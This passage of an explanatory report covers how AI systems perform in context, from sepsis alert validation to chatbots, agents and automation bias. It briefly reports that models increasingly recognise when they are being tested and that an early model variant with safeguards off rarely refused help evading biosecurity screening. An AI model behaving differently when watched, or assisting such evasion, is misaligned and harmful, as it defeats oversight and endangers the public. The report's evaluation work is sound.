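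*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) showed how much the timing matters. The study calculated the model's performance on 77,582 hospitalisations at the same medical centre three times, each time counting a different set of scores.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Share of alerts correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
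| Scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before staff ordered any test or treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model used antibiotic orders as an input, so its score could rise after a doctor suspected sepsis and ordered antibiotics. The model would then appear to have predicted something the doctor already knew. In 85% of the sepsis cases, staff had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria. An earlier cut-off also leaves the model with less data, which could account for part of the drop. Even so, an AUROC of 0.47 means the model did no better than chance when a warning would have been most useful.

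### The same model at other hospitals

*Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction* (2023) compared the performance of Epic's first model across nine hospitals in one network, using more than 800,000 patient encounters. The AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 and tended to be lower where sepsis was more common. It was 0.54 and 0.56 at the two hospitals with the most sepsis, where about 12% of patients had it, and 0.72 at the two with the least, where the rates were 4.0% and 4.8%. There were exceptions, including a hospital with a sepsis rate of 6.5% and an AUROC of only 0.60.

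The model also did worse at hospitals with more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients. Nine hospitals are too few to separate the effects of these factors, since a hospital that treats many cancer patients will probably have more sepsis too.

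*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools from 34 sites. The review, led from the New York hospital group Northwell Health, found an average AUROC of 0.65 for the sepsis model (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70). That average comes from only three of the 22 studies: the nine-hospital study and the two Michigan studies, which cover overlapping periods at the same medical centre.

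The confidence interval describes the uncertainty in the average, not the range of results a hospital should expect. Five of the 11 individual results fell outside it. Patel and colleagues estimated that 99.7% of the variation between results reflected real differences rather than chance, so 0.65 is a poor guide to performance at another hospital.

Some of Epic's other tools did better. Its deterioration index, which predicts transfer to intensive care or death, averaged an AUROC of 0.79, close to Epic's own figure of 0.80, although individual results ranged from 0.63 to 0.85. The end-of-life index averaged 0.76, compared with Epic's figure of 0.89.

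Epic replied that the review mostly covered its first-generation models and that hospitals can adapt its current sepsis model to their own patients. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports that Epic also said it already advises customers to validate models locally. All 11 sepsis results are indeed for the first model, but by Epic's count, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using that model in August 2025.

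### The newer, locally adapted model

Epic released its second sepsis model in 2022. It uses a different statistical method from the first, and hospitals can train it on their own past patients' records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the model on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, all of which had trained it on their own records. To compare the sites, the researchers found the score cutoff at each one that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

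| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of alerts correct at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

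The new model had a higher AUROC than the old one at every site when the researchers ran both on the same patients. The old model's AUROC was between 0.65 and 0.84.

The differences between sites are still large, especially in the thresholds. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, probably far fewer. Emory would catch more cases with Michigan's threshold of 14, but it would also raise many more false alarms. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, yet only one in five of its alerts was correct, because only 1.8% of the patients in its analysis had sepsis.

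The bottom row of the table shows a limit that the AUROC doesn't reflect. The model can't give a reliable score in the first hour unless the laboratory has returned a blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count. At Michigan, this removed 30% of sepsis cases. If those patients counted as missed, the model's sensitivity there would be 42% instead of 60%. At a hospital with a slow laboratory, the exclusion could remove a larger share of cases.

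In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), Dutta, McMurry and colleagues evaluated the same model at nine hospitals in the Boston-based Mass General Brigham health system. They trained it on local records and found an AUROC of 0.89 across 198,494 encounters.

It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from local training. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the version Epic supplies, without local training, at three other Boston-area hospitals. Its AUROC, measured by a similar method, was 0.86, about the same as that of the locally trained versions. But the patients were different, so we can't tell from these studies whether local training would have helped.

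### Why some models travel better

Sepsis Watch, a model from Duke Health in North Carolina, has kept a high AUROC outside Duke. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested it on 205,005 encounters at four emergency departments run by Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. The AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960.

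The emergency department setting probably helped. Sepsis that begins outside the hospital is easier to predict than sepsis that develops during a stay, and emergency patients range from people with sprained ankles to people with organ failure, which makes them easier to rank by risk. Epic's newer model also performed best in the emergency department at Mass General Brigham, where its AUROC for sepsis in the next eight hours was 0.90, compared with 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. In Wong and colleagues' study, AUROCs were 0.90 and 0.92 at the two health systems where most sepsis began in the emergency department, close to the results for Sepsis Watch. The four Summa sites also belong to one organisation, which makes them a weaker test than four unrelated hospitals.

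Performance also depends on a model's inputs. A model that uses antibiotic orders depends on how quickly local doctors order them, whereas a measurement such as blood pressure means the same thing everywhere. But the usefulness of a measurement can still vary between wards. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* examined nine services in one hospital. In the emergency department, 95.1% of the clinical variables had a statistically significant association with sepsis, compared with 37.7% in intensive care. Lactate, a blood marker that rises when tissues lack oxygen, was the only variable associated with sepsis in all nine services. Differences in patient numbers could explain some of this, because a small service is less likely to produce significant results.

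A system with a high AUROC can still produce many false alarms. Valan and colleagues also reported an area under the precision-recall curve of between 0.18 and 0.25 for Sepsis Watch. This measure is roughly the share of alerts that are correct, averaged across thresholds, so a nurse at a Summa hospital could expect most alerts to be false at many thresholds.

### Why the published figures are hard to compare

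Sepsis has no single test, and researchers use several definitions. Dutta and colleagues applied three of them to the same patients and the same scores:

- Sepsis-3, common in research, requires a suspected infection (staff took a culture and gave antibiotics) together with organ dysfunction. It counted 5,832 cases, and the model's AUROC was 0.89.
- SEP-1, which US hospitals use for quality reporting, requires signs of inflammation as well as organ dysfunction. It counted 2,366 cases, with an AUROC of 0.94.
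- The Adult Sepsis Event, a public health surveillance definition, looks for sustained antibiotic treatment together with organ dysfunction. It counted 3,881 cases, with an AUROC of 0.85.

The choice of definition changed the AUROC by 0.09, almost as much as the difference between the best and worst of the four health systems.

The unit of analysis matters even more. These models produce a new score about every 15 minutes, and researchers can evaluate either one score per patient or every score. Tuttle and colleagues did both. With one score per patient, the AUROC was 0.86 and there were 6 false alerts for every correct one. When they checked the scores hour by hour to see whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC was 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every correct one.

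The per-patient method makes the model look better. For a patient with sepsis, it used the highest score in the eight hours before onset and excluded any earlier false alarms. For a patient without sepsis, it used the highest score of the whole stay, but half of those stays lasted less than five hours, which left little time for a false alarm. The hourly figure may be unusually low because the researchers calculated an AUROC separately for each hour after admission and averaged the results, so they never compared a patient who had just arrived with one who had been stable for days. Wong and colleagues, who pooled all the scores, found AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis in the next 12 hours.

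The apparent number of false alarms also depends on how long a prediction is given to come true. At Michigan, staff would have had to check 69 high scores to find one followed by sepsis within 4 hours, 35 for sepsis within 12 hours, and 8 for sepsis at any time in the stay.

### Fixing the outcome before the test

A hospital can avoid most of these problems by measuring the system on its own cases, which is called local validation. Before anyone sees the results, it should decide what counts as sepsis, when sepsis begins and which scores count. Otherwise it could choose whichever definition makes the system look best. It should also write down in advance the lowest sensitivity and the highest number of alerts it would accept.

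The right definition depends on the purpose of the alert. A hospital that wants earlier treatment should count only scores from before staff began testing or treating for sepsis, as in the bottom row of Kamran and colleagues' results. A hospital that wants to improve its official quality figures has a reason to use SEP-1.

Outcome definitions also differ in reliability. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* (Lee, In and colleagues, 2026) grades them for studies of lung and breathing complications around surgery. It gives the top grade to outcomes that were reviewed by experts, confirmed by a scan or defined by validated clinical criteria, and the lowest to unchecked billing codes. In that field, only 9 of 59 publications reported a test at an independent institution.

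A definition that software can apply to thousands of records still needs checking by hand. Dutta and colleagues reviewed 35 randomly chosen records to confirm that their database queries worked. This kind of check should include some patients who deteriorated without receiving antibiotics. Sepsis-3 excludes them because it requires a culture and treatment, but they may be the patients an alert could help most.

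### Running a silent trial

In a silent trial, the system scores patients in real time, but their clinicians can't see the scores. Before a silent trial at Mass General Brigham, researchers matched the model's inputs to the names and codes in the local records and trained the model on about 250,000 encounters from early 2023. From March to August 2024, the model scored every adult in the hospitals every 15 minutes, and the software stored the scores.

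Hiding the system's output from staff during the test keeps it from influencing the measured accuracy. If nurses can see an alert, it may prompt them to order a culture and antibiotics. Those orders are part of the Sepsis-3 definition, so a false alarm could become a recorded case of sepsis and make the system look more accurate. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk because the alerts in their study were live. However, they found that sepsis rates stayed in line with earlier years, which suggests that any distortion was small.

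A silent trial can also expose faults that a test on stored records would miss. For example, a stored blood result may be labelled with the time a nurse drew the sample, even if the laboratory reported it an hour later. A test on stored records could then give the model the result before it would be available in practice.

It may not be safe for a hospital to switch off an alert it already relies on. For this reason, the four health systems decided they couldn't run both Epic models silently. A hospital in this position can keep the old alert live while running the new one silently, although the old alert will still affect which patients staff test and treat.

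A silent trial can't measure whether staff will respond to the alerts or whether patients will benefit. Dutta and colleagues cite only one study that found a possible improvement in outcomes with an Epic sepsis model. In that study, the odds of a sepsis patient dying in the hospital fell by 44% after it introduced alerts. But the study identified patients from billing codes, and staff who are looking harder for sepsis may find milder cases, which would lower the death rate even if treatment didn't improve.

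### How many cases the trial needs

The precision of a sensitivity estimate depends on the number of patients who have the condition. For a 95% confidence interval, the standard formula is:

*n* = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *d*²

where *n* is the number of sepsis cases, *p* is the expected sensitivity and *d* is the margin of error. Suppose a hospital expects a sensitivity of 80% and wants to know it to within 5 percentage points. Then:

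*n* = 3.84 × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 246

To get 246 sepsis cases, a hospital needs about 3,500 admissions if 7% involve sepsis, as at Michigan in 2021, or 12,300 if 2% do. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many cases.

Sensitivity usually determines the length of the trial, because the same data give more precise estimates of other measures. Those 3,500 admissions include about 3,270 patients without sepsis, enough to estimate a specificity of 85% to within about 1 percentage point. The system would raise about 690 alerts, enough to estimate the proportion of correct alerts to within 3 or 4 points.

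The hospital needs 246 cases for each subgroup it wants to assess separately. With only 50 sepsis cases in a subgroup, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points, so the hospital could detect a serious problem but not a modest one.

### Checking subgroups

An average can hide poor performance among the patients who matter most. In 68% of encounters in the Mass General Brigham trial, the patient went home from the emergency department. Hardly any of these patients had sepsis, and the model correctly ranked most of them as low risk, which raised the overall AUROC. Among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75, compared with 0.89 overall. A hospital that plans to use the alert on its wards should look at the lower figure.

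Age can make a similar difference. At the Tufts hospitals that Tuttle and colleagues studied, the AUROC was 0.87 for patients under 34 and 0.75 for those over 69. But at a threshold of 25, the model caught 35% of sepsis cases in the younger group and 67% in the older one, because older patients tended to have higher scores whether or not they had sepsis. The younger group included only 54 cases, so its sensitivity is uncertain by about 13 points either way. Still, a nurse who knows only the overall sensitivity of 62% would probably trust a low score too much in a young patient.

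The useful subgroups depend on the setting. For sepsis, a hospital can group patients by characteristics such as ward, age, sex, ethnicity, recent surgery and whether the infection began in the hospital. If the hospital chooses the subgroups before the trial, it is less likely to mistake a chance result for a real weakness. It can then train staff on the weaknesses it confirms.

### Choosing a threshold and estimating the workload

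A hospital can use the trial's results to list the sensitivity and number of alerts at each possible threshold. Statistical software often picks a "best" threshold by weighting sensitivity and specificity equally. At Mass General Brigham, this rule gave a threshold of 9 for all patients and 18 for those admitted through the emergency department. But few hospitals would consider a missed case of sepsis and an unnecessary check equally bad, so the choice is a medical judgement, as it was for the ovarian tumour model.

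The threshold also has to fit the staff available. At a threshold of 9, the model caught 82% of sepsis cases and flagged 21% of encounters. That is about 42,000 encounters in 168 days, or 250 a day across nine hospitals, and about 29 of each day's flags would be correct. Assuming a nurse needs ten minutes to check each patient, the checks would take about 42 hours of nursing time a day, or nearly an hour and a half for each case found. Doctors would have recognised some of those cases without the alert.

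This estimate assumes one alert per patient, but a score can stay above the threshold for hours. Many hospitals therefore mute further alerts temporarily after the first. Wong and colleagues found that muting for eight hours would greatly reduce alerts, although most of the remaining ones would still be false. In Tuttle and colleagues' hourly analysis, however, eight hours of muting cut the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.53, probably because an early false alarm silenced a later, correct one. A hospital can replay the scores from its silent trial under different muting rules and count how many timely warnings each rule would suppress.

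### When to test again

A local validation measures performance in the hospital as it was during the trial, so the hospital should decide in advance which changes would prompt another one, such as a software update, new laboratory equipment, a new type of ward or a change in how doctors diagnose and treat sepsis. It should also schedule a repeat test in case nobody notices a change.

A hospital can easily monitor the number of alerts. If it averaged 140 a week during the trial, chance alone would usually keep the weekly count between about 117 and 163, so a week with 190 deserves investigation. Concept shift can leave the count unchanged, so the hospital also needs to check patients' outcomes.

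Dutta and colleagues recalculated the AUROC every week and found no drift over the five and a half months. They had about 243 sepsis cases a week, almost exactly the number in the sample-size example. A hospital with five cases a week would need nearly a year to collect that many, and its weekly results would vary widely by chance.

Once the alerts are live, the treatment they prompt also affects the records. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, which describes the introduction of Sepsis Watch at Duke, acknowledges this problem. Comparing the sepsis rate before and after the launch, as Wong and colleagues did, is a simple way to look for a large effect.

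### What small hospitals can do

Two of the Mass General Brigham hospitals were critical access hospitals, a US category for small rural hospitals. Together they had 102 sepsis cases during the trial, which gives a margin of about 8 points around a sensitivity of 80%. They would have needed about 13 months to reach 246 cases.

A small hospital can run a longer trial or pool its results with those of similar hospitals. In Wong and colleagues' study, each health system analysed its own patients by a common method and shared only the results, so no patient data left the site. Small hospitals could do the same if they agree on the definition of sepsis and also look at each site separately. A small hospital can also run the model on several years of its own stored records, though these may reflect an earlier alert or older procedures.

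Even a small trial can detect a system that is failing badly. Suppose the supplier promises a sensitivity of 80% but the true figure is 33%, as at Michigan in 2021. Among 30 sepsis cases, the hospital should expect the system to catch 24 at the promised sensitivity and 10 at the true one. A system with 80% sensitivity would catch 17 or fewer less than once in 100 such trials.

Alerts are much more common than sepsis. If staff review the records of 100 flagged patients and find that 28 had sepsis, they can estimate the share of correct alerts to within about 9 percentage points. They can't tell from this review how many patients with sepsis the system missed. Until a small hospital has enough cases to estimate that, it shouldn't let staff treat the absence of an alert as a sign that a patient doesn't have sepsis.

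## How does context affect general-purpose language models and agents?

A hospital can test a sepsis alert, which does one job, by running it on past patients and counting the errors, but a general-purpose system has no single job to test. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "general-purpose" for AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The best-known examples are large language models, which generate replies to a user's text and power chatbots such as ChatGPT. An agent is a system in which a language model carries out a series of actions, such as opening files, searching the web and sending emails.

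A sepsis alert takes a fixed set of measurements as input. A language model's input is whatever the user types, plus any attached documents, the earlier conversation and instructions from the deployer that the user doesn't see. Two clerks who ask about the same case in different words therefore give the model different inputs. The outcome is also harder to define for a letter, which can be written in many acceptable ways, than for sepsis, which a patient either developed or didn't. Nobody can calculate an error rate for letters until someone decides what counts as a bad one.

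The system itself can also change. The company that runs a chatbot can replace the model behind it overnight and keep the product's name.

### Ability is uneven across tasks

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on it in September 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, so a better model has almost no room to improve on that score.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers had scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test kept 92 pairs of proposals where the scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale and the researchers felt confident. The paper estimates that human researchers agree with the test's answers 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Claude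 Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, so even this result is barely distinguishable from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance.

Baig and colleagues published these scores in late August, days before OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, the model that did so well at mathematics, so their results don't include it. They think future models could close the gap with human researchers.

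The correct answers in TASTE are the researchers' opinions, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked. How the test pairs proposals also matters. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of 74 pairs in which the proposals addressed different questions. When both addressed the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how directly each proposal answered it.

Models perform better on some research tasks than on others. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed experiments for eight AI research problems while a separate AI wrote the code. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human expert's results with less than half the computing time (a ratio of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37). In political science, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar's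 published work but mostly failed to choose better questions.

Another test had almost the opposite result. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave models the research literature as it stood in 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the researchers' broad directions but did much worse on concrete approaches. The two tests measure different things, since a proposal can be good without resembling anything researchers later published. But a manager who read only one would learn the wrong rule about which parts of a research project to give to a model.

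Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a more general divide, a "growing chasm" between performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and on open-ended ones. A computer can check a proof or test a program, but no such check exists for whether a research question is worth asking. In their own first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents had written. Sherburn also describes the TasteVal problems as open-ended, but each attempt received a numerical score, so the models always had a clear target.

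One possible cause is a lack of suitable training data. In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) propose that some human abilities shape behaviour but are hard to infer from it alone. Their examples include common-sense reasoning and metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking). A model trained on human writing would then get little information about these abilities. This is a hypothesis, and the data needed to train models on these abilities doesn't exist yet.

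Much office work is open-ended. A clerk who summarises a complaint has to decide what matters in it, and there is no single correct summary. A model's mathematics score therefore does little to predict how well it will write one.

### The software around an agent

The same model can also perform differently in different software. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules. MindStudio, a company that sells tools for building AI agents, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the test organisers' standard software and 99.9% with an adapter made for OpenAI's models. According to R&D World, the adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one call to the next. A company that connects the model to its own software may get a score closer to the lower one.

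Small differences in reliability matter more for agents because their work has many steps. Suppose an agent needs 20 steps to process an invoice and can't recover from a mistake. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and errors are independent, the agent finishes correctly with probability

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

If an old accounting system with slow pages cuts the success rate per step to 95%, the agent would process about 36% of invoices correctly (0.95²⁰), compared with 82% in the other office, although each step is only slightly less reliable. An agent that notices and corrects its own errors would do better, but in February 2026 Bengio and colleagues listed recovery from basic errors in longer workflows as a weakness of leading systems.

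### The public and medical chatbots

A model that can answer a question correctly may still not help the person who asks it. The clearest evidence is *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, an Oxford-led randomised trial by Bean, Payne and colleagues in *Nature Medicine*. The University of Oxford announced the results on 10 February 2026 in *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*.

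In the trial, 1,298 adults in the UK each read one or two of ten medical scenarios, such as a 20-year-old student with a sudden, severe headache, and imagined being the patient. They then chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the best course of action for each scenario, and four others had drawn up the lists of relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group whose members could use whatever they normally would at home, usually a search engine or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 responses.

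The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant listed one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the best course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
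| Participant chose the best course of action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

Participants who used a chatbot were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and they were worse at identifying relevant conditions. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high.

The first three rows show at which stages participants missed correct answers. Some answers never came up in the conversation, partly because participants left out symptoms. The researchers read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with an incomplete message, and participants added more details later in only seven of those. Even when the model mentioned a relevant condition, participants included one in their final answer at most about half the time. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions participants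 listed, 38.7% were correct, barely better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random.

The wording of a message could also change the advice. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar terms. The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. A patient sees only one reply, so they cannot know that a slightly different message would have led to the opposite advice.

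Exam questions and simulated users, two common substitutes for testing with real users, did not predict these results. The researchers selected 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored over 80% on the questions for a scenario that fewer than 20% of its users got right. They also replaced the participants with simulated patients played by language models, which chose the best course of action 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far above the human results. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, the ten simulated patients were either all right or all wrong about what to do, whereas real people varied much more.

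The study's design partly explains the gap between the models and their users. The models working alone got a complete description written by doctors, which no real patient could supply. The participants also weren't ill, and someone with a real headache might describe it better or be too frightened to think clearly.

The trial ran from August to October 2024, so its models were also more than two years out of date by the end of 2026. Newer models probably have more medical knowledge and may ask better questions. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether such gains would help real users, because the old models could already identify a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. Medical knowledge wasn't the main problem, so higher exam scores alone wouldn't fix it. Doctors can have this problem too. In an earlier study that the trial cites, doctors using a language model did worse than the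 model did alone.

### How people generalise from one task to another

Success at a hard task is less reliable evidence of success at an easy one for a language model than for a person. Someone who can prove a theorem can almost certainly add up a restaurant bill, but language models have more uneven abilities. Researchers often call this unevenness a "jagged frontier", a term that spread after a 2023 experiment with management consultants. People are used to judging other people's abilities, and the study of mental models in the first section found that they expected an AI agent that was good at one task to be good at others.

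Language models may encourage this mistake. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, argue that a tool that will attempt almost anything can create the illusion that it is competent at everything. Language models also present invented facts in the same fluent, confident style as true ones, so users can't rely on the style to spot errors. In the medical trial, one participant justified a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

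In earlier studies by Papenmeier and colleagues and by Raux and Dreyfuss, people judged a system less accurate after it failed at an easy task than after it failed at a hard one. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such failures also make people less willing to use a system.

In one experiment, 577 US adults watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. It got one, three or five wrong, and the errors were either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, with a reward of 50 cents if it produced the right diagram. The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. The average was 23 cents when the errors were on the simplest diagrams and 25 when they were on the most complex, a difference that could be due to chance.

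The bids also suggest that people adjusted less than they should have. A participant who cared only about the average payoff would bid 50 cents times the chance of success, so a bid of 27 cents implies an expected success rate of 54%, and 21 cents implies 42%. The tool's success rate in the demonstration fell much further, from 90% to 50%. However, participants had to write their own instructions for the tool and may have doubted that they could, and cautious people would also bid less.

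Anthis and colleagues suggest that what matters is whether users can see the pattern in a system's errors, even if the pattern is unusual. For example, people aren't confused by a calculator that is superhuman at arithmetic but can't hold a conversation. The errors in the experiment followed a simple pattern, and participants saw the diagrams in order of difficulty, which made the pattern easier to spot. An office worker sees a chatbot's errors in no particular order, across dozens of kinds of tasks, and may not recognise many of them as errors. The experiment therefore gives some reason to think people can accept uneven ability if someone explains it to them, but it didn't test whether they would discover it on their own.

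### When the model changes

What users learn about a model can quickly go out of date. OpenAI published GPT-6 Astra's system card, which describes its safety tests, on 3 September 2026 and launched GPT-6.2 Astra less than eleven weeks later, on 17 November. A deployer that spent two months testing the first model would have had little time to use the results before the newer one launched.

A new version of a model can be better at some tasks and worse at others. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has trouble working out what the user wants, a weakness that had seemed to be solved. This is one commentator's judgement, but an office that used the old model to interpret vague customer requests would have good reason to test the new one before switching.

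Behaviour can also change without a new model name. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of whether the model would refuse to help people evade biosecurity screening. An early variant, with an outer layer of safeguards switched off, rarely refused. SecureBio reported this to OpenAI on 30 October and received updated variants on 6 November. The new variant refused every request. The full product refused throughout, and all of this happened before the public release. Still, OpenAI had reversed a behaviour within about a week while keeping the name GPT-6.2 Astra.

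Once a product is in use, the supplier may make a change like this without telling users, which is called a silent update. Suppose clerks have learned that a chatbot often gets dates wrong, so they check every date and skim the rest. If an update fixes the dates but makes the chatbot more likely to leave out a customer's second complaint, the clerks will keep checking dates and miss the omission. The chatbot doesn't produce a weekly count of alarms that could reveal the change, as a sepsis alert might.

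Some suppliers let business customers choose a dated version of a model and keep it until the supplier retires it. A deployer can also ask for a contract that requires advance notice of changes. A deployer with neither option has to rerun the same test cases regularly to detect changes. A language model can answer the same request differently even when it hasn't changed, so one different answer is weak evidence of a change, but a clear rise in the error rate is worth investigating.

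### What a deployer can validate

A deployer can't test everything a general-purpose model might do, but it can test the tasks it plans to use the model for, with its own documents and instructions, the people who will do the work, and the model version they will use. This is the local validation described for sepsis alerts, except that the deployer has to define the task first.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its staff, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. The six included the two models at the top of Epoch's index of AI capabilities. The results apply to Epoch's work and standards, so another organisation could reach a different conclusion about the same models.

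A developer's published figures are no substitute for testing a model where it will be used. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra and found that the reported hallucination rate, which measures how often the model makes things up, fell from 4.2% to 2% within hours, while the previous model's rate fell from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had corrected the numbers to reflect its best estimate of the available model's performance. Even a stable figure would only measure performance on OpenAI's questions, which may have little in common with a housing office's. Bengio and colleagues also report that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which makes any test a weaker guide to how they behave in real use.

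Suppose a housing office wants a model to draft replies to tenants' complaints. It could collect 100 past complaints and decide in advance what counts as a serious error, such as a wrong deadline or a missed report of a gas leak. The medical trial suggests measuring three things separately:

- how often the model's draft is acceptable when it gets the complete file and a carefully written instruction
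- how often the draft is acceptable when ordinary staff write the request in their own words
- how often the letter is acceptable after staff have edited and approved it

If most errors appear at the second stage, the office could give staff standard wording for the request. If the drafts are good but the final letters aren't, staff are changing correct text or failing to notice mistakes, and a better instruction won't help. The office should also try several wordings of each request, since one wording's success doesn't show that others will work.

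A test without errors still leaves some uncertainty. If the office finds no serious errors in *n* letters, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the true error rate is roughly 3 ÷ *n*. For 100 letters, that is 3%, so an office that sends 2,000 letters a month could still send up to 60 with serious errors. This limit applies only to letters like the ones in the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that the absence of observed failures in its safety tests "does not establish reliability across settings".

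When a new version arrives, the office can run the same complaints through it and compare the errors one by one. If both versions get 10 letters wrong but only two are the same, the error rate hasn't changed, but the new version makes eight errors that staff haven't learned to expect.

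## Why do competent users miss a system's errors?

A housing officer who knows every deadline in the complaints procedure can still approve a letter with the wrong date. The officer's knowledge helps only if they check the date against the rule. Research on why people skip such checks began in aviation, long before chatbots existed. Psychologists describe two related problems, complacency and automation bias.

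### Complacency and automation bias

Complacency means monitoring a system too little because it usually works. Automation bias, or giving a system's output too much weight, leads to two kinds of error. Suppose a benefits office's software flags a claim as suspicious because the applicant has given two addresses. A letter in the file explains that the applicant has moved, but the caseworker stops the payment anyway. Following wrong advice like this is a commission error. The software doesn't flag the next claim, which includes an obviously forged payslip, and the caseworker approves it without opening the attachment. Missing a problem because the system didn't flag it is an omission error.

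Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on both problems and explained them in terms of attention. Answering the phone and dealing with people at the counter compete with checking the software for the caseworker's attention. Most checks find nothing because the software is usually right, while the phone keeps ringing until someone picks it up, so the caseworker's attention moves to the other tasks. This usually causes no harm, so the caseworker has no reason to start checking again.

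In the experiments, complacency appeared when people had several tasks at once. It affected experts as well as novices, and simple practice didn't overcome it. Automation bias also affected experts, and teams as well as individuals, so a second reviewer may not solve the problem. Parasuraman and Manzey also concluded that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias, a claim that later training experiments have tested.

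Inattention can clearly cause omission errors, because a caseworker who never opens the attachment can't notice a forged payslip. Its role in commission errors is less obvious, since the caseworker may have had the letter about the move on the screen. Parasuraman and Manzey argue that attention matters here too. Someone can open a letter without taking in what it means for the decision.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, observed this kind of superficial checking in 36 people supervising an AI coding agent. Sometimes the agent's code was correct, sometimes it failed the automatic checks, and sometimes it contained a defect that the checks didn't detect. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident, even though many had checked the code themselves. Some ran generic tests that couldn't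 have revealed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misinterpreted it.

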